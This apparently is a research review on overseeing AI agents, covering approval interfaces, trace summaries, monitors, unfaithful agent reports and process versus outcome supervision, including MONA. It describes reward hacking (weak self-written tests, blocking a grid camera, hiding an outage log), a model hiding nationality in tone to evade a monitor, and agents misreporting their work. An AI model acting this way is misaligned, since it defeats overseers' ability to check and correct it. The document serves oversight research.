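The last interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, quotes the user's original restriction and shows exactly what the agent is about to do. Directly above the buttons, it states the combined effect, which in the invoice case is that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind this statement. The ledger doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer has to compare it with the restriction.

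Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first interface to the last, and 22.5 of those points came from showing people more information. Reorganising the same facts around the consequence accounted for the other 8.3 points, or 7.9 after statistical adjustment. The 95% credible interval for the adjusted figure ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so reorganising the facts may have made no difference to unsafe approvals. It did seem to save reviewers about five seconds per decision.

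The ledger also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they had the ledger or the log. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a file that passed through several others, and that a small diagram might work better.

Unsafe requests are much rarer in ordinary use than in this study. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and reviewers approve and refuse at the same rates as the volunteers. Replacing the short description with the ledger would then stop about three more unsafe requests, but reviewers would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones. Approval fatigue would probably reduce the benefit further.

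### Why a reasonable process can mislead

The ledger helps a person decide on one pending action, but after a long task they may want to know whether the whole result is right. They could watch the agent throughout. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that live supervision helped people avoid manipulative website designs, but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load. Most people will want to come back later and read an account of what happened.

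*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested different accounts of an agent's work in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows a trace of its plan, actions and screenshots, with summaries in between.

In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once and used the existing trace to check its work. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Many participants found the trace too long and repetitive to review comfortably.

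The second study compared three shorter accounts of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the main steps in order. A written summary linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family wouldn't bring guests. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the written summary and 65% with the specification.

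People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the aquarium's website, looked up the prices and compared them, as a person would, without showing that one of the prices was a guess. A manager could read that the cloud-bill agent had listed the idle servers, backed them up and deleted them, and see no reason to check whether every backup had worked.

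But participants also found it hard to judge an answer without knowing how the agent had reached it. With the specification, they went back to the full trace more often and spent about nine minutes on each wrong answer, compared with seven for the flowchart. The three designs were also tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference in error-finding.

In the third study, the researchers linked the specification directly to the full trace and compared this interface with the original display. Each participant judged eight answers, four of which were wrong. The researchers measured the differences with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

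| | Original display | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The new interface helped people find errors faster, but it barely improved their accuracy and made them more confident when they were wrong. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the original interface. With so few participants, these estimates are imprecise, and the interval for the time saved includes zero.

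How the researchers made the specifications may partly explain the false confidence. They wrote the specifications by hand but followed the agent's reasoning, even where it was wrong. If the agent wrongly stated in its trace that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these prominent ticks made people more confident. A tick beside "backups kept" would be more useful if a program had checked for the backups.

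### Checks that don't expose the defect

People can also test the result themselves, but they may choose a test that can't reveal the problem. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. For two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a stated requirement but passed the checks that participants had to run before handing it in. The researchers recorded the participants' eye movements, typing and tests.

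Participants fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far people got:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
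| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. The largest drop came between the first two stages. Nearly everyone did some extra checking, but many only reran a supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the program added up a customer's charges but wrongly ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

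In the cloud-bill case, an engineer might confirm that the bill has fallen and the website still loads. Neither check would reveal a missing backup, but trying to restore from backup would.

Time spent reliably distinguished people who fixed a defect from those who missed it, but eye movements didn't. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. However, finding and fixing a defect takes time, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reviewers are better.

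A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty, with participants fixing 8% in one task and 75% in another, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

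### Finding choices the agent never raised

Reviewers would choose better tests if they knew which of the agent's decisions to question. A monitor could look for decisions that affect the result but that the agent never mentioned to the user. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, created a benchmark called AgentMonBench to measure how well language models do this in software projects. It has three sets of 100 examples:

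- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted some requirements from a project's description. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the remaining description leaves open, such as how to score unanswered questions.
- In SilentSwap, they changed five behaviours in each project so that the code no longer matched its description but still passed the existing tests. For example, a program that should accept only exact answers might now accept similar ones.
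- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something a coding agent had done. The monitor sees only the record from before the objection and has to identify the decision that caused it.

The researchers also organise the evidence into what they call an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. An ordinary program takes a session record and groups what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it responded into units. It then groups related units by task and links the groups. Every unit keeps a reference to the original record. The program doesn't use a language model, so the graph can't contain events that a model invented. The monitor then reads the organised evidence and makes the judgement.

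In the real sessions, the graph helped all eight models find relevant evidence. The best models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 61% of sessions with the graph and 55% without it. Identifying the decision itself was harder. The highest score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.52 with the graph and 0.51 without it. A monitor can therefore find the right part of the record and still misunderstand why it matters.

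Averaged over three models, the monitor found correct evidence in 67% of sessions for the shortest third of records, but in only 42% for the longest. Using the graph raised that share by 11 percentage points for the longest records.

Sun and colleagues also added the method to Codex and tried it on five research tasks based on known problems. In one, the agent had to check its connection to an outside service. The check passed only because the agent reused a saved response and never contacted the service. Codex told the user that the connection was untested only when it had the added review. With the review, it also disclosed the main problem in the other four cases, but five selected cases can't show how often the method would succeed or raise false alarms.

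The real sessions are also limited to decisions that users noticed and objected to. If an agent deleted old backups and nobody found out, the session couldn't enter the benchmark. Such unnoticed decisions may also be harder for monitors to detect.

### Building summaries from the record

A monitor can also summarise a long record in layers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this to detect misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer, launched in October 2024. A language model first summarises each interaction, including what the user wanted and what happened. It then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report cites individual interactions so that a person can check them.

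The second layer can reveal harm that the first can't. A request to click a button on a website may be part of a software test, but thousands of such requests may be a scheme to defraud advertisers. The model also had instructions to flag harm nobody had listed in advance, which led it to flag attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

Anthropic's staff compared individual summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether there was harm. But small error rates add up when a report combines many summaries. If a model summarised each of the cloud-bill agent's 30 skill calls with the same reliability, and the errors were independent, the chance that all 30 summaries were complete enough would be

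0.98³⁰ ≈ 55%

Other tools let a person move between layers. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides a record into the overall activity, the actions that serve it and the individual operations. Twelve developers used both the tool and a plain log to look for failures in a team of agents, and reported an average of 3.67 failures with the tool and 2.25 with the log. The tool was especially helpful for spotting poor plans and skipped steps. The researchers had no definitive list of failures to check the reports against.

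*MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the user a slider with five settings, from the title of each stage to the raw log. In a test with 15 people who used an agent for data analysis, participants completed 9 of 10 tasks with this tool, 9 of 10 with a version of *DiLLS*, and 5 of 10 with raw logs. Both summary tools also warned about suspicious steps, so the summaries may not explain all of the improvement over raw logs. Even with the summary tools, the agents' results often looked complete but contained questionable assumptions that caused no visible failure.

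These two tools rely partly on the agents' descriptions of their own work. *DiLLS* prompts the agents to describe their plans and progress. One participant noticed that the agents had reported progress when they had only repeated an earlier attempt. *MUSE* starts a new stage whenever the agent reports that it has finished the last one. If the cloud-bill agent deleted old backups before reporting that it had finished moving files, the deletion would appear under "move old files".

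An agent's final report is an even weaker basis for oversight. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real sessions with coding agents and found that the reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. At that rate, a report on the cloud-bill task would mention about 55 of the 600 commands. Leaving out routine commands is sensible, but the reports covered no more of the work in sessions that later needed human correction. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done.

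Some reports are wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported fixing a database's setup, although its code discarded every instruction for creating the tables.

The ledger and the behaviour graph both show that a program can build a useful level of description from recorded actions, so an overseer doesn't have to adopt the agent's divisions or descriptions. For the cloud-bill task, a program could group all 600 commands by what they changed: servers deleted, backups deleted, files sent outside the company and contracts signed. The manager would then see "nine backups deleted" even if the agent had invented the subgoal of removing old backups, never named it and spread the deletions over several skills.

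Such a summary still depends on what the software records and which changes people choose to list. It wouldn't include a backup that the agent deleted through an unrecorded program, or a harmful change that fitted none of the categories. The manager also can't tell from the number of deleted backups whether one was the last copy of the customer records, so they need a way to open the entry and see each file. Even then, they may not know why the agent deleted the backups, which makes it harder to predict whether it would do so again.

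A list of changes also leaves out what the agent failed to do. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to know which sources the agent hadn't consulted and what it had looked for but not found. The manager might likewise need to know that the agent never checked whether anyone still used a server. That information is most useful before the agent deletes the disk, so the program has to update its summary during the task and show it to the manager before each irreversible command.

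## Supervising steps or results during training

A manager who sees "nine backups deleted" can stop the cloud-bill agent this time, but the agent may try the same thing next month. Whether it does depends largely on its training, because training feedback changes how likely the agent is to pursue a subgoal, even one that no person wrote.

*Self-Credit* (2026) describes a common way to train agents on long tasks. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if not. The training method then compares each attempt with the others. Suppose the cloud-bill agent reaches the 20% target in two of four attempts. The average reward is 0.5, so in the simplest version every command in a successful attempt gets a credit of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and every command in a failed attempt gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

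If both successful attempts reached the target by deleting old backups, the delete commands earn +0.5, just like the commands that found idle servers. A careful inventory in a failed attempt earns −0.5. After many rounds, the agent will tend to look for backups to delete. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) likewise criticizes methods that treat a whole solution as one unit, since they can't identify which step caused the success or failure.

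### Two ways to score the same work

Suppose an attempt has H steps, with states s₁ to s_H and actions a₁ to a_H. Outcome supervision adds one number to the record of the attempt, while process supervision adds one number per step:

outcome: (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_H, a_H, R)

process: (s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, …, s_H, a_H, r_H)

The difference is easy to see in a school problem from Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. A man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. How many masks does he use every two days? A language model gave the right answer, 12, but one of its steps was nonsense:

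| Step | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 outings × 2 masks = 6 masks a day | 1 | 1 |
| "there are 2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Final answer: 12 | 1 | 0 |

The outcome label is the same at every step because it records only whether the final answer is right. The process label records whether everything up to that step is right, so it stays at 0 after the first mistake.

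Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict such labels for new solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) scored a whole solution by multiplying the predictions for its steps. If a reward model gave these three steps probabilities of 0.98, 0.10 and 0.90 of being correct, the solution would score about 0.09. A reward model that accurately predicted the outcome labels would score it close to 1.

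### What the first comparisons found

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on school maths problems. One model learned only from whether its final answers were right, and the other learned to imitate full solutions written by people. Their final answers were wrong at nearly the same rate, 23.5% and 22.3%. But when the final answer was right, the first model's reasoning contained a mistake 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the second. The human raters disagreed about many steps, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

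A reward model trained only on final answers judged steps better than expected. Its predictions agreed with the process labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the outcome labels it had learned from. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a valid step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a bad step can be the easiest way to a good score. For instance, an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction might learn to manipulate its users.

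Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more feedback. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A model based on GPT-4 then wrote many solutions to each test problem, and a reward model picked the one it rated highest. With process supervision, the chosen solution was right for 78.2% of the test problems. On questions from recent science and maths exams, it was right 72.9% of the time with process supervision and 63.8% with outcome supervision. The two reward models learned from different data, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

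However, Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions. They didn't use its scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they didn't test how that model might learn to make its steps look good.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

Lightman and colleagues could separate steps easily because they had trained their model to start each one on a new line. Agents produce a mixture of reasoning, commands and results, which researchers divide in different ways. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) counts each complete model response as a step, whether it contains reasoning, a tool call or a final answer. *HISR* (2026) assigns rewards to longer segments, each corresponding to a subgoal. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes AgentPRM, which scores each step for promise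 and progress, and SWE-TRACE, which scores software work against a written list of criteria.

Even for plain reasoning, *TRACES* (2026) finds no agreed definition of a step. Some methods cut the text at sentences or fixed markers, and others ask a model to divide it. *Pinpointing crucial steps* (2025) chooses cuts by looking for places where the model was unsure what to write next, but keeps them some distance apart and at the ends of sentences. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that a badly placed cut can make valid reasoning look wrong.

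The cloud-bill agent's fourth step, moving old files to cheaper storage, shows why the size matters. For each folder, the agent should copy the files, check the copy and delete the original. Suppose it skips the check for one folder and the copy is incomplete. A rater could receive this work in units of three sizes:

- **The whole of step 4, perhaps 100 commands.** The rater sees that the old folders are gone and the new storage is full of files, and gives a good score. The unit is so large that it hides the missing check.
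- **One command.** The rater sees "delete folder 17", which is right after a successful check and wrong without one. The unit is too small to judge.
- **All the commands for one folder.** The rater sees a copy followed by a deletion with no check in between, and gives a bad score.

The number of steps can also change the score by itself. If a reward model gives every step a 99% chance of being correct and the score is the product of these probabilities, the same work scores 0.99⁶ ≈ 94% as six plan steps, 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74% as 30 skill calls and 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2% as 600 commands. Developers who compare attempts this way would favour agents that divide the same work into fewer steps.

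This is a particular problem when the agent decides where its steps end. In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, the model marks the boundaries in its own text. If some divisions earned more reward than others, an agent could learn to put an unchecked deletion in the middle of a long step that otherwise looks acceptable. Developers can avoid this by having a separate program divide the record, for example by grouping all the commands that affect one folder.

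Dividing the work into steps also doesn't guarantee that anybody judges each step. *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) treats each segment of reasoning as a single choice but gives a reward only for the final answer. Other methods calculate step rewards from results by running the agent to the end several times from the same point and counting how often it succeeds. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls such estimates unreliable and says they become infeasible on long, complex tasks.

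Even an accurate estimate of this kind doesn't measure whether a step is acceptable. If the cloud-bill agent reaches its target in 5 of 10 runs started just before it deletes the backups and in 8 of 10 started just after, the deletion earns a high step reward. This happens because the feedback on each step measures only progress toward the final saving.

### How much a result can teach about the steps

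Human labels for every step are expensive, so developers want to know whether they need them. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions learning from results is not fundamentally harder. The reason is that the totals from enough different attempts can reveal what each step was worth. Suppose three runs of the cloud-bill agent each combined two measures, and the company knows only the total saving per day:

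retire a server + shrink a server = $50

retire a server + move files = $30

shrink a server + move files = $40

The only values that fit are $20 for retiring the server, $30 for shrinking one and $10 for moving files.

In general, the learner starts with a set ℛ of possible step-reward functions. It picks the function r̂ whose sums come closest to the recorded totals, by minimising

Σ (r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)²

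over all the recorded attempts. It then uses r̂ to fill in the missing step rewards and applies any learning method that requires them. Let J(π) be the true expected total reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) the total that r̂ predicts. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|ℛ|/δ) / n)

where n is the number of recorded attempts and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". C measures how well the records cover what π would do. For every state and action, one divides how often π would reach that state and take that action by how often it happened in the records. C is the largest of these ratios.

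Researchers had expected to need records that covered whole attempts, which is much harder. Suppose a task has 30 choices between two actions, earlier choices don't affect later situations, and the old policy chose at random. A new policy that always takes the first action does so twice as often as the old one, so C is 2. But the old policy would have produced the new policy's complete sequence only about once in a billion (2³⁰) attempts.

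Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is no harder statistically than process supervision "up to polynomial factors in horizon", but these factors can be large. To keep the bound the same as the horizon H grows, the number of attempts n has to grow in proportion to H³. Going from 30 skill calls to 600 commands multiplies H by 20, so keeping the same bound would take 8,000 times as many attempts if nothing else changed. The number actually needed may be much smaller, because the bound is only an upper limit.

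The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The learner works from attempts that somebody has already recorded.
- The records include the actions that the new policy would take, in the states where it would take them, often enough to keep C small.
- The true reward function is in the set ℛ.
- The total reward is the sum of the step rewards.
- The chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

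The coverage condition is a problem for language models because their state is usually the entire text so far. Two attempts that differ early therefore never share a later state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering states then amounts to covering whole attempts, and most of the advantage disappears.

The gap between supervising steps and supervising results can be bigger for agents that gather their own experience as they learn. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes in many such cases. But it also constructs a two-step problem where the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With a reward for each step, the number of attempts grows only with the square of the number of features.

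More importantly for oversight, the theorem is about how much data a learner needs, not whether its methods are acceptable. It compares two ways of reporting the same reward. If the company subtracts $100 from the total whenever a backup disappears, the learner can eventually trace the loss to the delete command. But if only the invoice counts, the totals contain no information about backups, and more attempts won't help. People who label steps often add information that the outcome score doesn't contain, and the theorem doesn't show that a learner can do without that information.

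The reconstructed step rewards can also be wrong when their totals are right. If two steps always occur together, r̂ can be $10 too high for one and $10 too low for the other without changing any total. That may do no harm when the learner chooses a policy, but an auditor shouldn't treat r̂ as a judgement of each step.

Jia and colleagues prove a related theorem about step rewards calculated from results. An action's advantage under a fixed policy, like an option's in the option-critic, is the expected total reward after taking it minus the expected total if the policy chooses as usual. Replacing the original reward with the advantage at each step doesn't change which policy is best, whereas using the expected total itself can lead to a worse policy. The theorem supports using advantages to speed up learning. But if deleting backups is the best way to earn the original reward, it is also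 the best way to earn the advantages.

### Rewarding each step for how promising it looks

Human judgements of each step don't solve this problem by themselves. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up all the rewards that follow an action, so a large reward at the end can outweigh a poor score for an early step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call the result multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent gets a high total reward through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

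MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It works as follows:

1. The agent takes a step and receives any immediate reward, rᴵ.
2. An overseer judges how useful the step is likely to be for the rest of the task. This judgement becomes a second reward, rᴬ. The overseer may think far ahead but doesn't use what later happens as a result of the step.
3. Training strengthens or weakens the step according to rᴵ + rᴬ alone. Rewards for later steps don't count towards it.

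Suppose the cloud-bill agent could begin in one of two ways. It could list what each server is used for, or it could move the log of outages to a place where the program that grades its work can't read it. The overseer doesn't realise that the second step would hide outages, but sees no use for it either:

| First step | Immediate reward | Approval | Later rewards | Ordinary total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
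| List the servers' uses | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Move the outage log | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to move the log because all three rewards are added together. Under MONA, which ignores the later rewards, it learns to list the servers instead. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick, as long as moving the log doesn't look useful.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA the agent has no incentive to influence later states and rewards, but it can still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. The proof concerns only what training rewards, so it doesn't rule out an agent that pursues a long scheme for some other reason.

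### What MONA prevented in tests

The researchers tried MONA in three small environments designed to invite hacking. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader rewarded tests for being correct but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests so simple that poor code could pass them. Its measured reward was higher than that of the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

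In the second, a model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan based on the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, although the researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion. When the researchers changed the nationality labels, its decisions became much less accurate. The change did not affect the model trained with MONA, which did about as well as is possible without knowing nationality.

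The monitor didn't cause the hidden signals in this case. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone. But in general, penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative, because the model may learn to omit something and still act on it.

The third environment was a small grid where the agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game once it detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with one box, then push both in and collect two rewards. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the published results for a neural-network version of this test. The agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of runs with ordinary training. It never did so with MONA, and it completed the intended task in 99.9% of those runs.

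These tests are far simpler than real work, and the two with language models had only two steps each. The approval in the grid also came from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath replaced it with approval from models that had learned to recognise intended and hacked behaviour. The best version produced no hacking, but the agent did the intended task in only 11.9% of runs. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million originally, so the agent may not have learned enough to succeed or to hack.

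How the overseer forms the approval also matters. In the loan test, the researchers tried passing each rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model and using the quality of the copy's decision as the approval. The agent learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the hacking returned. Step rewards calculated from later success have the same weakness, because they also reward whatever leads to a good result. Farquhar and colleagues recommend that the overseer predict how useful a step will be without seeing its consequences.

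### The price of limiting the agent to approved plans

An agent trained this way may miss good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. In Go, missing such a move would have no offsetting benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward might be wrong, a strategy the overseer doesn't understand could be either brilliant or a way of exploiting the reward's flaws.

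An agent trained with MONA can still do more than its overseer could alone, because recognising a good step is often easier than thinking of one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly reflects how well an expert would do after each step, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. If it reflects how well the best possible policy would do, the agent learns an optimal policy. They nevertheless advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they expected developers to be able to detect and correct most reward hacking. They thought it might be needed for much more capable systems, or where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

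### Step length and planning without approval

MONA doesn't stop a hack that fits into a single step. In the programming test, for example, the model could write code that recognises the expected test cases and returns stored answers. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough that the overseer can judge each one and none can do unacceptable damage.

Developers can also let training count the rewards from several steps at once. With a horizon of h steps, the agent maximises

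r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(h−1) r_h + approval of what comes next

With a horizon of h = 1 this is MONA, and with h equal to the length of the task it is ordinary reinforcement learning. In the camera test, a longer horizon led to more hacking, but it also helped the agent do the task when the researchers made the approval less accurate. A developer with a poor overseer may have to choose between an agent that achieves little and one that plans further ahead without approval.

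The horizon determines how far ahead an agent can plan for reasons the overseer never endorsed. If the cloud-bill agent trains with a horizon of one command, an early command can earn credit for helping a later one only if the overseer recognizes that it is useful. With a horizon of 20 commands, about the length of a skill, the agent can learn any sequence of 20 that earns a good reward, including one that disables an alarm at the start and benefits at the end because the alarm is off. With a horizon of 600, the overseer's approval doesn't affect how the steps fit together.

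If the agent's own skills serve as steps, its learned stopping points set this limit. When an option that usually ends after 20 commands runs past 60, the agent plans more than three times as far without approval. If one option takes over the whole task, as sometimes happened with the option-critic, the limit no longer offers any protection. A developer would therefore need to set a maximum option length that the agent can't change.

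Even so, a shorter horizon doesn't always make an agent safer or less capable. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that looks better over two steps leads to a heavy loss later. A short-sighted agent can also begin a hack by accident if the first step looks good, but they think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks.

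### When checking the result is enough

Sometimes an overseer can ignore the steps. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when people can reliably and completely evaluate the result, and a computer-checked mathematical proof comes closest to meeting that condition.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. No person could read it all, but within a day the people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it as correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions that they checked:

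1. The statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this.
3. The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs accepted it, including some that other people had written in different programming languages.

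Only the first condition requires mathematical judgement about what the result means, and that judgement covers a short statement rather than 17 million lines. Programs can check the rest. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms and that the copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte. Without these checks, someone could have made the proof easier by adding an assumption or changing a definition.

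If the statement is right and the checker is sound, any proof the checker accepts is good enough. Claude could have invented thousands of strange intermediate results as subgoals, and nobody would need to approve them, because the checker would reject a false one. This satisfies the overseer's condition for the truth of the theorem, and it covers every way of reaching the result, including ways nobody foresaw.

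Checking the proof doesn't make it understandable. Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) ran his own successful checks and began writing a guide for human readers with the help of AI models. The second draft, dated 22 November, had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements it didn't prove. A mathematician needs such an explanation to use the ideas elsewhere, but not to know whether the hypothesis is true.

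In the MONA programming experiment, the model, rather than people, wrote the tests that defined success, so it could make them easy to pass. The equivalent in mathematics would be to let Claude write its own definition of the Riemann hypothesis and then check only that the proof matched it.

A valid proof also doesn't show what the agent did to find it. If an agent broke into other computers for extra processing power, the checker would still accept its proof. Checking the result is enough only if the result contains everything people care about, or if other safeguards, such as a sandbox, prevent harm while the agent works.

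The cloud-bill agent's invoice is a much poorer result to check. The company could improve the check by having a program restore every backup, test the website and compare the list of contracts with last month's. During training, these checks could lower the agent's reward if it lost a backup, no matter how. On live servers, though, a failed restore might reveal the loss too late to recover the data.

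## Dividing limited human attention between the levels

Some review therefore has to happen while the agent works. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of allocating scarce attention. A simple model helps compare the options.

### Reviewing everything or reviewing a selection

To stop a harmful action, an overseer has to review it and also recognise the harm:

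P(stopped) = P(reviewed) × P(caught | reviewed)

Reviewing more actions raises the first probability but lowers the second, because people tire.

Suppose the cloud-bill agent issues one harmful command, which is equally likely to be any of the 600. An engineer confirms every command and does as well as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The chance of stopping the harmful command is then

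(50 × 17% + 550 × 5%) / 600 = 6%

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports a median time of 16.3 seconds for a short approval prompt. At that rate, about 600 prompts take 2.7 hours.

Suppose the engineer reviews only the 12 irreversible commands, using the same study's ledger, which links each request to its consequence. Reviewers with the ledger caught 75.8% of unsafe requests and took a median of 33.2 seconds per review, so 12 reviews take less than seven minutes. If these 12 commands account for a share s of the harm, the engineer stops 0.758 × s of it. This prevents more harm than reading everything if s is more than about 8%.

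The sum is only illustrative, because it combines rates from different studies, and reviewers would probably catch less where harm is rarer than in the ledger study. Using one study for both rates raises the threshold considerably:

| Source of the catch rates | Catch rate over all 600 | Catch rate over the 12 | Selection wins if its share of the harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both studies, as above | 6% | 76% | 8% |
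| Anthropic's testers only | 6% | 17% | 35% |
| The ledger study only | 45% | 76% | 59% |

The last row assumes that the engineer stays as alert for 600 commands as the volunteers did for 12, which is unlikely. Still, the case for reviewing only some of the commands depends heavily on whether those commands account for most of the harm.

### Choosing what to review

*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a task's tools determine how much of it is reversible, so people can know this before the agent starts. That is plausible if each tool does one thing, but less so for a command line, which can do almost anything.

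In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) treat reversibility as dependent on the details of each call and on what the company has saved. They set three conditions for undoing an action exactly: somebody must have a full record of the earlier state, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Even then, undoing can do damage. In their file tests, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased changes that someone else had made since.

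Suppose the cloud-bill agent changes how long the storage provider keeps backups from two years to 30 days. Anyone can change the setting back, so a simple rule would classify the command as reversible. But if the provider deletes the older backups that night, changing the setting back the next morning won't recover them.

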